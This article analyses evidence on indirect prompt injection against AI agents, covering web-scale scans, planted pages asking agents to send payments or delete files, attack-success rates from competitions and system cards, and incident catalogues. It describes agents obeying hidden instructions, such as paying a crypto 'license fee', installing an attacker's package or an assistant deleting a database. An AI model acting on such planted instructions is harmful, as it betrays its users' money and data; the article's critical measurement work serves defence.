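In *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive covers blogs, forums and comment sections on the English-speaking web. It contains little social media because it skips pages that require a login or disallow crawlers. Google has also seen prompt injections on social media but is leaving them for a separate study.

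Software first searched for pages containing stock phrases, such as commands for a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Google's model Gemini then classified each phrase as either part of the page's subject or suspiciously out of place, and people checked the results. The filtering was necessary because most pages with these phrases were articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some website authors played pranks, such as telling assistants to change their tone, and others asked for useful context in AI summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google labels only two categories malicious: a small number of attempts to steal data, and a number of sites with commands to delete the user's files.

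Google judged even these attempts to be unsophisticated. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and its example of attempted data theft came from a website author running an experiment. It found few of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, so attackers had apparently not begun using them at scale.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

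### Does 32 percent mean threefold growth?

Google scanned other editions but published only this one comparison, and two data points are not enough to establish a sustained growth rate. If the category grew by 32 percent every three months, a projection Google does not make, it would be about three times as large after a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04). If it gained the same number of pages each quarter, it would be 2.28 times as large. If the rise was a single jump, it would still be only 1.32 times as large.

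Google does not give the absolute numbers, which affect how uncertain the growth rate is. A 32 percent rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If pages with malicious instructions appear independently of one another, the smaller numbers give a 95 percent confidence interval for the quarterly change that runs from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 122 percent. If the same rate continued for a year, the range would run from a drop of more than half to a 24-fold increase. With the larger numbers, the yearly range would narrow to between 2.5 and 3.7 times the starting count.

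The size of the archive also varies from month to month, so a larger edition could contain more malicious pages even if the web had not changed. Google does not say whether the 32 percent refers to the number of malicious pages or to their share of all pages.

The security company ESET's count of malicious agent skills is easier to interpret because it includes absolute numbers. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the count rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. An increase that large is probably not due to chance, but ESET may have found more malicious skills partly because there were more skills to examine.

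### How many pages there are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of count that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They reviewed 27,860 matches and rejected more than half, leaving 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages were on only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers treat these figures as a minimum because their search could miss disguised wording, other languages and text inside images.

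They then added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half were meant to make a model produce rubbish, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors. Some instructions fell into more than one group. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or a model's system prompt, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

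Those last two groups most closely match Google's malicious categories and together make up about 1 percent of the total. Google searched different editions with different filters, so its number could be much higher or lower. But if it started from about 170 instructions, a 32 percent rise would mean only 54 more. A single website could account for that by adding one sentence to the template for all its pages. In the data that Khodayari and colleagues collected, one host had the same instruction on 458 pages, and the 157 destructive commands came from just 24 hosts.

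For text added by a site's operator, the number of hosts is therefore a better guide than the number of pages. Operators added 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. People who supply content to a site, such as job advertisements, added another 18 percent, and fewer than 2 percent came from comments and other user posts. Much of this activity looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages, and little of it appears to involve theft.

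Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. At least 8,600 already contained a planted instruction three months earlier, and at least 5,672 did a year earlier. Even if every page without an older copy was new, the total for this sample grew by at most 13 percent in those three months and 71 percent in the year. The true growth would be smaller if any pages lost their instructions before October.

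That is well short of threefold. But the ceiling applies to planted instructions of every kind and to the period before Google's comparison began, so the small malicious group could have grown faster. The October count also can't be added to Google's curve as a third point, because the two teams used different phrases and filters.

The number of planted instructions on the web in any one month depends on removals as well as new attacks. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in the pages' ordinary content were gone. Some had been in job listings that had since closed, and some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page.

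### Pages that ask agents for money

Forcepoint published its search in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples from live websites. Two targeted agents that can make payments. One gave step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed agents to a donation page on the payment service Stripe. Sewani does not report how many pages Forcepoint searched, so the examples do not show how common malicious instructions are.

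Sewani often assumes the worst about whoever wrote the hidden text. One hidden text asked for an API key but also told the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Another asked for a poem about corn, and a third wanted the word "cows" repeated in summaries. Sewani thinks a comment labelled "AI funnies" was made to look like a developer's note, but it could be a developer's joke. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous.

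The page with the request for $5,000 also appears in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Adding the two companies' findings would count it twice. Unit 42 describes twelve cases from its own monitoring, including attempts to make agents buy running shoes and subscribe to a paid plan.

Unit 42 also describes a page with stronger evidence of fraud, which it first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Its author had hidden 24 separate injection attempts in the code, apparently to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve the page. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a checker in use.

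Data destruction made up 14.2 percent of Unit 42's detections, but destructive commands were only about 1 percent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious pages than a general archive does. Unit 42 does not give the total behind its percentages, and its text and chart disagree on the share of attempts to get past content moderation (9.5 percent in the text, 5.5 in the chart). It also rates severity by what the attacker seems to want, so a hidden request to delete a database is "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database.

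A later discovery, which the security company Zscaler reported in July, looks more like planned fraud. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website for a fake Python software library. Its author had filled it with search terms to raise its search ranking. Hidden text gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency), worth a few dollars. Zscaler suspects the author kept the fee small to stay within agents' spending limits.

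### Do shared templates mean shared tools?

Sewani noticed the same wording on several sites and said this suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". The shared wording is thin evidence for that, because Forcepoint found the pages by searching for four stock phrases, so the results would have resembled one another however many people had written them. Anyone can also copy a well-known injection from an article. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two April reports, notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

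The larger dataset has the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues sorted its instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of them covered 95 percent of cases. They think this shows that the practice is becoming routine, but add that their data does not show coordination. Their search relied on known phrases, which makes repetition more likely in the results.

Some of the repetition probably comes from shared software. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly as many put an instruction in X-LLM, an unusual HTTP header (information that a web server sends along with a page and that browsers do not display). The close match suggests a common program or a single operator. But the instruction would only waste a model's processing time, so any shared tool was not necessarily criminal.

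Zscaler has firmer evidence of a connected campaign. It traced the false Python site to a GitHub account with ten repositories linked to similar websites. Those sites asked agents for small payments for other reasons, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. Copying could explain a shared phrase much more easily than a shared account.

### Planted instructions and obedient agents

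Each of these pages is at most an attempted attack, and a count of them does not show whether any of the steps needed to cause harm took place. For a page to cause harm, an agent must visit it, the program around the agent must pass the planted text to the model, and the model must follow the instructions. The agent must also have a tool that can carry them out.

About half of the instructions in the combined dataset were in HTTP headers, which an agent that receives only a page's text would never see. Planted instructions were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular websites than on less popular ones, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer of them than a simple page count suggests.

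Because cryptocurrency payments are public, the Zscaler case is one of the few in which researchers can look for evidence that an attack worked. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the website requested. In Zscaler's test, four of 26 models made the payment, so the attack could have worked on some agents, but there is no evidence that it worked outside the test.

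### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, several news sites reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection. One report, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), credits research that the security company Proofpoint released in July, so the reports do not independently confirm one another. According to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026), Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums developing, refining and advertising these tools. Prices started at about $150 a month.

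An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Criminal sellers also have reason to exaggerate. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a different kind of tool, an automated hacking program, whose seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers. The security company Bitsight could not verify the claim.

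Bitsight also measured what people discussed on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67 percent, compared with 45 percent for AI topics in general. The 67 percent combines all three subjects, so interest in agents could explain most of the rise even if mentions of injection barely changed. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent, partly because police takedowns and moves to closed channels changed where criminals talk. Some of the new discussion was forum members analysing the FakeGit campaign, which had already been reported.

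## Tests of how often agents obey injected instructions

Injected text does harm only if agents act on it, so researchers measure how often they do. They give an agent a task, place an injected instruction in content it will read along the way, and repeat this many times. The attack success rate depends heavily on who wrote the injected instructions and what the researchers counted as an attempt.

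The attack success rates reported for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, vary widely with the test method. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a public competition succeeded against the model in 0.5 percent of attempts. When the organisers replayed a selection of attacks that had already worked on some model, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. In another test, which used "very strong" attacks, the success rate was 4.7 percent for one attempt and 63 percent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These figures can all be correct because the methods differed, but comparing figures from different tests would not show which model was safer or whether models had improved.

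### A competition with 464 attackers

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, whose models were among the 13 tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools for work in fields such as finance or healthcare, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

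In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked the action and a language model judged the answer. Attackers saw each response and could reword the injected text as often as they liked before submitting it. They also saw the whole conversation that the agent would read and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than attackers outside a competition usually know.

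Dziemian and colleagues seem to go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. They divide the successes by all attempts, including rough drafts that participants never submitted. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, about 13 percent succeeded. A skilled attacker with a finished text could do much better than the average attempt.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over the two main rounds, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between science test scores and attack success was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Most of the models ran without "thinking", the reasoning a model can write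 out before it answers, so the rates may differ with it turned on.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses has the best chance with text developed against a strong one. One participant wrote 63 slight variations on one text, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

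Developers have since replaced many of these models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition, held between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should be closer to real conditions than prepared scenarios.

### The developers' own reports

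Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two tests of indirect injection. In the first, an automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the injected text. Its attacks succeeded 0.21 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77 percent against the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.32 and 2.94 percent for two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and cautions that none of these figures is the probability of a breach in real use.

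OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so some of the improvement may come from practice against the same attacker. To check for this in its jailbreaking tests, the company kept one attacker out of training. It does not describe a similar check for indirect injection.

For the second test, Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its competition rounds in early 2026. The attacks' wording was fixed, so nobody could adapt it to Astra. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are better evidence of progress than those of the first test because outsiders wrote the attacks, although Astra might do worse against people who could study its replies.

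Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Anthropic describes it as more resistant in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). However, Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of Claude Code and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Refusing a harmful user is a different ability from resisting instructions that a third party has hidden in text, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

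Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's test give an idea of the level that Opus 5.5 matched. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, which reports that attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 percent within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0 percent.

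But OpenAI's card reports 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, also within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test. The two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings. Because the figure for one model differs by seven percentage points between two such similar tests, Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent cannot establish how much those two models differ.

Anthropic also tests agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that for Opus 4.8, the company's safeguards cut the success rate per attack attempt from 31.5 to 0.5 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from the safeguards, not the model's own resistance. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are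 typical, a true rate of about 2 percent could produce that result. Anthropic makes its claim for its own software, so other companies' browser agents built around Opus 5 may not have the same protection.

Every model can also fail in a particular setting even when attacks succeed much less often on average. For LivePI, a benchmark of indirect injection, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists overall attack success rates in May 2026 from 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat* lists a 100 percent success rate in the group-chat cases for all five models. There were only 15 such cases, so the true rate could be nearer 80 percent, still far above any model's average. Wizwand lists results without describing the tests, so these figures are weaker evidence than the competition's.

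### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent and n = 100, this is about 63 percent. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts when p is 1 percent and about 346 when p is 0.2 percent, so making a model safer increases the number of attempts needed roughly in proportion to the reduction in p.

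The table checks the formula against several tests that report rates for both one attempt and many. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, which describes a test in which that model operated a screen without safeguards. Each row covers a separate test, so the rows do not form a series.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
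|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's in every row, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the average for a single attempt is still 1 percent. But after 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the one weak scenario and failed in the rest, so the overall rate is 10 percent instead of the 63 percent the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports an extreme case of such differences, in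 which all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed.

The outcomes of attempts that reuse the same text are also correlated. In the competition, an attack that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran it. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, almost all reruns on that model would have failed.

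Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees why one wording failed can write a better one. In the Reprompt attack on Copilot, the second request succeeded because the safeguards covered only the first. Defenders also learn, and may block the sender after a few failures. The formula is therefore a reasonable warning against trusting a low rate for one attempt, but it doesn't reliably predict how often attacks on a particular system will succeed.

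When an attacker sends one text to 10,000 agents at a success rate of 0.2 percent, the attack succeeds against 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the agents run the same model with similar settings, a given text might fool none of them or several hundred.

### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers also run automated attackers against a model to make it more resistant. They keep all the injections that work and train the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of injections can give less protection than a smaller one. Zorz (2026) reported the study on 20 November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

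The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of attacks, rewarding the copy when it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

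They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, another benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on. Two of the three allowed the injected text to be revised over roughly 250 attempts per task. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the injected instructions in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5 percent), and the copy trained on the smaller one obeyed in 11 (27.5 percent). These results do not show that training on the larger collection made the model easier to hijack than the original.

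The difference is only eight tasks, and two separate samples of 40 would differ by that much by chance about one time in ten. The researchers made three more comparisons, using another model and another training method. The larger collection did worse in two and better in one, by at most two tasks each time. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages describe tasks known to be vulnerable.

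He and colleagues think duplicates explain why the larger collection protected less. An attack tool earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could meet this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on a thousand versions of one trick may learn little about resisting others.

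To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each injection and reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20 even as it added more attacks, and PISmith's stopped rising early. Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives extra reward for working attacks that use a new strategy, and its score reached about 0.60. This supports their explanation, although the scoring depends on a language model's judgement and they checked it against only one family of outside attacks.

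Attackers who could revise their text still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks against models trained with the full PIPETTE system. That system also uses a different training method, so the improvement may not come only from the variety of attacks.

Near-duplicates can distort measurements as well as training. The competition's organisers removed exact copies before calculating their rates, but they still counted the 63 versions of one participant's text as separate successes. A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many different strategies those attacks used.

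An agent with a low attack success rate may also have become less useful. In the same study, with no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before training and about 16 percent after one form of training. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something like an order will seldom obey an attacker, but it will also do little for its user.

### Planted text that stops attacking agents

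Attackers use agents too, and those agents also read text that others control. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted text protected the system. Tracebit sells decoy files and credentials that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. It built an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account with ten possible routes of attack. It then gave agents a login with few privileges and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything. In some of the 152 runs, one decoy credential contained a short text on a subject that the agent's model or its provider refuses to handle.

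Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93 percent of the runs without the planted text and in none of the runs with it. The average across all five models tested fell from 57 to 5 percent, and the share of runs in which an agent completed at least one attack route fell from 91 to 15 percent. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained administrator access and a lasting foothold in 60 percent of the runs without the planted text and in none of the runs with it.

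These effects are large enough to be convincing even though each group of runs was small. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, it had about 15 for each model and condition, and the true success rate could be as high as about 20 percent even if none of the 15 succeeded. The clean accounts contained no decoy, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy itself. However, an ordinary credential seems unlikely to make so many agents give up.

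The agents stopped partly because of refusals, which are different from obeying an instruction. In many cases Tracebit got better results by adding ordinary injection techniques, such as an urgent note addressed to the agent, so obedience probably played some part. In October, Tracebit (2026) described newer texts meant to draw an attacking agent into useless work or away from real targets, which is closer to how criminals use injection. An attacker who expected such texts could filter them out or choose a model without safety training. Tracebit did not test such models, or any from OpenAI.

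### What a lower rate changes for a chain

An attack chain succeeds only if every step does. Its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying success rates from separate tests can make an attack chain look much less likely to succeed than it is, because success at one step may make success at the next more likely. If three independent steps each succeed half the time, the whole chain succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. But if an agent that obeys the first instruction always completes the other two steps, the chain succeeds 50 percent of the time.

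In the baking club example, suppose the agent obeys the stranger's sentence 20 percent of the time, then finds the recipe 90 percent of the time, and then sends it 80 percent of the time. The theft succeeds in 14.4 percent of attempts. A model that obeys only 2 percent of the time reduces this to 1.44 percent. The club would get the same reduction with the old model if the secretary had to approve outgoing mail and stopped nine out of ten thefts. With either protection alone, a stranger who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 77 percent chance of getting the recipe. With both, the chance would be about 13 percent.

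An attack chain that depends on the model following injected instructions is thus less likely to succeed against a more resistant model, and the attacker has to make more attempts. Extra attempts are easy to make by email, but they may attract attention. Someone who had to open hundreds of issues on Cline's public repository would have been much easier to notice than someone who opened one and closed it after five minutes.

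Test scores, however, are a poor guide to whether an agent will obey an injected request that looks like part of its job. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the 13 models in the competition, but it obeyed the request to install a package in all of Khan's tests of the Cline attack. Codex usually did the same in Forever Security's tests.

A more resistant model also does not affect the steps that ordinary software carries out. If Cline's nightly job had not used the shared cache, that attack chain could not have worked, whichever model read the issue title.

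## Case catalogues and whether the attacks are growing

Tests can show how agents behave under attack, but not how often they are attacked. Catalogues of cases seem a better guide to frequency, but their findings differ. Brodt and colleagues report that attacks are growing steadily longer. OWASP found so few recorded incidents of prompt injection that it would have dropped out of the organisation's top ten risks based on incident counts alone.

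### Thirty-six cases over three years

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, marking which of the kill chain's seven stages each one included. Counting the marks in their table of cases gives these totals:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Mean | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 0% |
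| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.95 | 71% |

The average rose, but more than four-fifths of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure rests on three cases. After that, the share of cases with four or more stages went from 7 in 12 to 15 in 21. With samples this small, a difference at least that large would appear nearly half the time even if nothing had changed (p ≈ 0.47 in Fisher's exact test). The longest attacks in the table have not grown since March 2024, when Morris II reached five stages.

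The February 2026 version of the paper gives inconsistent totals. The abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages and the introduction at least 15, but the table contains 22. The figure of 15 covers only 2025 and January 2026. For 2024, the text gives the number of persistent attacks as five in one place and six in another, while the table has five. The text also gives two as the number that reached five stages, but the table has three. These errors don't affect the overall pattern.

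The coding rules matter more. Brodt and colleagues count an attack as persistent if its text stays in an email or document that the agent may later retrieve. EchoLeak counts as persistent on this basis, although the attacker needed to send only one email. Nine cases have this kind of persistence. If it were not counted as a stage, the share of cases with four or more stages would be 5 in 12 for 2024 and 12 in 21 for the later period, and the mean number of stages would be 3.50 and 3.67. The small rise after 2024 remains, but much of the length of these chains comes from attacking products connected to a mailbox or document store.

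Brodt and colleagues also coded some similar cases differently. They marked a planted GitHub issue as persistent in an attack on the Comet browser but not in one on GitHub Copilot. They counted three stages in the security researcher Rehberger's October 2024 attack, which used a web page to make Claude's computer-use tool run his program. His December 2025 attack on the same tool also began with a web page and ended with running code, but they counted four stages, adding lateral movement. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but the paper does not give them, and a handful of such choices could produce the whole difference between 2024 and 2025.

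The selection depends heavily on who was looking for attacks. Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and "popular" but give no rule for choosing them. Their references show that Rehberger alone produced 12 of the 36. Nassi, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the studies behind three more. All three have five stages, and they make up a third of the longest attacks in the table. Eight of the 17 cases from 2025 date from August, the month of the DEF CON security conference. A researcher preparing a conference talk has good reason to show how far an attack can go, even past the point where a thief would have the money and could stop.

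Nearly all of the 36 cases in the table are demonstrations. The clearest exception is the three-stage attack that won a player real money in the Freysa game of November 2024. The table is therefore good evidence that researchers learned to build longer attacks during 2024, but it contains too few real attacks to show whether criminals did the same.

### What OWASP counts

OWASP's quarterly incident round-ups are the nearest thing to a running record of 2026, but comparing the number of cases in each issue would be a poor way to measure growth. OWASP selects the cases, and it said the first 2026 issue was not meant to be exhaustive. The second issue contains six cases. The issues also cover periods of different lengths. In 2025, one covered January and February, and the next covered March to June. The first issue of 2026 runs to 11 April and the second begins on 1 April, so an incident in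 early April could appear in both.

The round-ups also cover much more than prompt injection. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the first issue of 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed roughly 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools to scout the agencies' systems and write attack programs, and did not need to plant text for a victim's agent.

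In June, OWASP published a longer report on agent security. Its 2025 edition had mostly listed plausible threats, while the new one lists vulnerability records, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The article's evidence does not fully support its headline. OWASP linked prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks, but one category may contain far more incidents than another. The article opens with the March compromise of LiteLLM, in which the attacker used a stolen token to publish altered versions. Another example, a coding assistant that deleted a company's database in 2025, involved no attacker.

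OWASP's researchers also tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents, and counted the security advisories (public notices of software flaws) for each. The workflow platform n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a project is more dangerous. An advisory records a flaw whether or not anyone exploited it, and a company that searches its own product carefully and publishes what it finds will have more of them. Frequent releases also raise the count, because they add new code in which to find flaws. Seven of the projects released new versions at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

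An advisory for an agent also does not necessarily concern prompt injection. One flaw in OWASP's report let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the editor Cursor runs commands, so that a command the user had already approved as safe did something else. An injected instruction could set up such an attack, but so could other methods. Real injection flaws may also go unrecorded. None of the three vendors affected by Comment and Control published an advisory or a CVE, so anyone counting from vulnerability databases would miss that attack.

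### The 7,714 incidents

OWASP combined a vote of security practitioners with incident data to rank the top ten risks for language-model applications in its 2026 edition. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, which sells security-testing software, OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86 percent) had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

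Practitioners ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also reports. Its low ranking by incidents is more surprising because OWASP defines prompt injection broadly, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user who means no harm.

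The weighting does not fully explain how prompt injection stayed at number one. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which OWASP ranked second and on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed, would score 2 and rank higher. OWASP may have averaged the size of each vote and count instead of the ranks, so the result is not necessarily wrong. But the practitioners' judgement evidently had great influence, and prompt injection's first place is poor evidence that incidents were common.

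OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It says few successful attacks reach a public database because developers work hard to stop prompt injection, so the public count "understates the risk". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as proof that the defences are working.

The controlled tests give this some support, since newer models followed injected instructions less often. But the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, or if many had succeeded unnoticed. Google's researchers found little sign that attackers were using the advanced techniques published in 2025, which suggests that the count is low partly because there were few serious attempts. The defences did not work well in the tests by Khan and by Forever Security, where agents installed an attacker's package nearly every time.

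Classification could also account for some of the gap. If an injected email makes an assistant leak a file, a person sorting incidents could reasonably classify it as sensitive information disclosure. If instructions on a web page make an agent delete something, the same person might choose "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act. A system that assigned each incident to one category would then undercount the method of entry and overcount the consequences. Neither article explains how OWASP handled such overlaps.

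### Databases with thousands of entries

The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, each matched to OWASP's lists and other standard lists of AI risks. Its severity scale runs from "Critical" down to "Info", a label security teams normally use for findings that do no direct harm. Its compilers describe it as a curated index of publicly disclosed security incidents in generative and agentic AI, which is a much wider subject than prompt injection. Comparing its size with Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases therefore does not show how much attacks have grown.

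The AI Incident Database is closer to a list of events than a list of flaws. But its entry on Cline is hedged, and the OECD monitor's summary of ZombieAgent is mistaken, so anyone using either database to count completed prompt injections would have to check the original account of each case.

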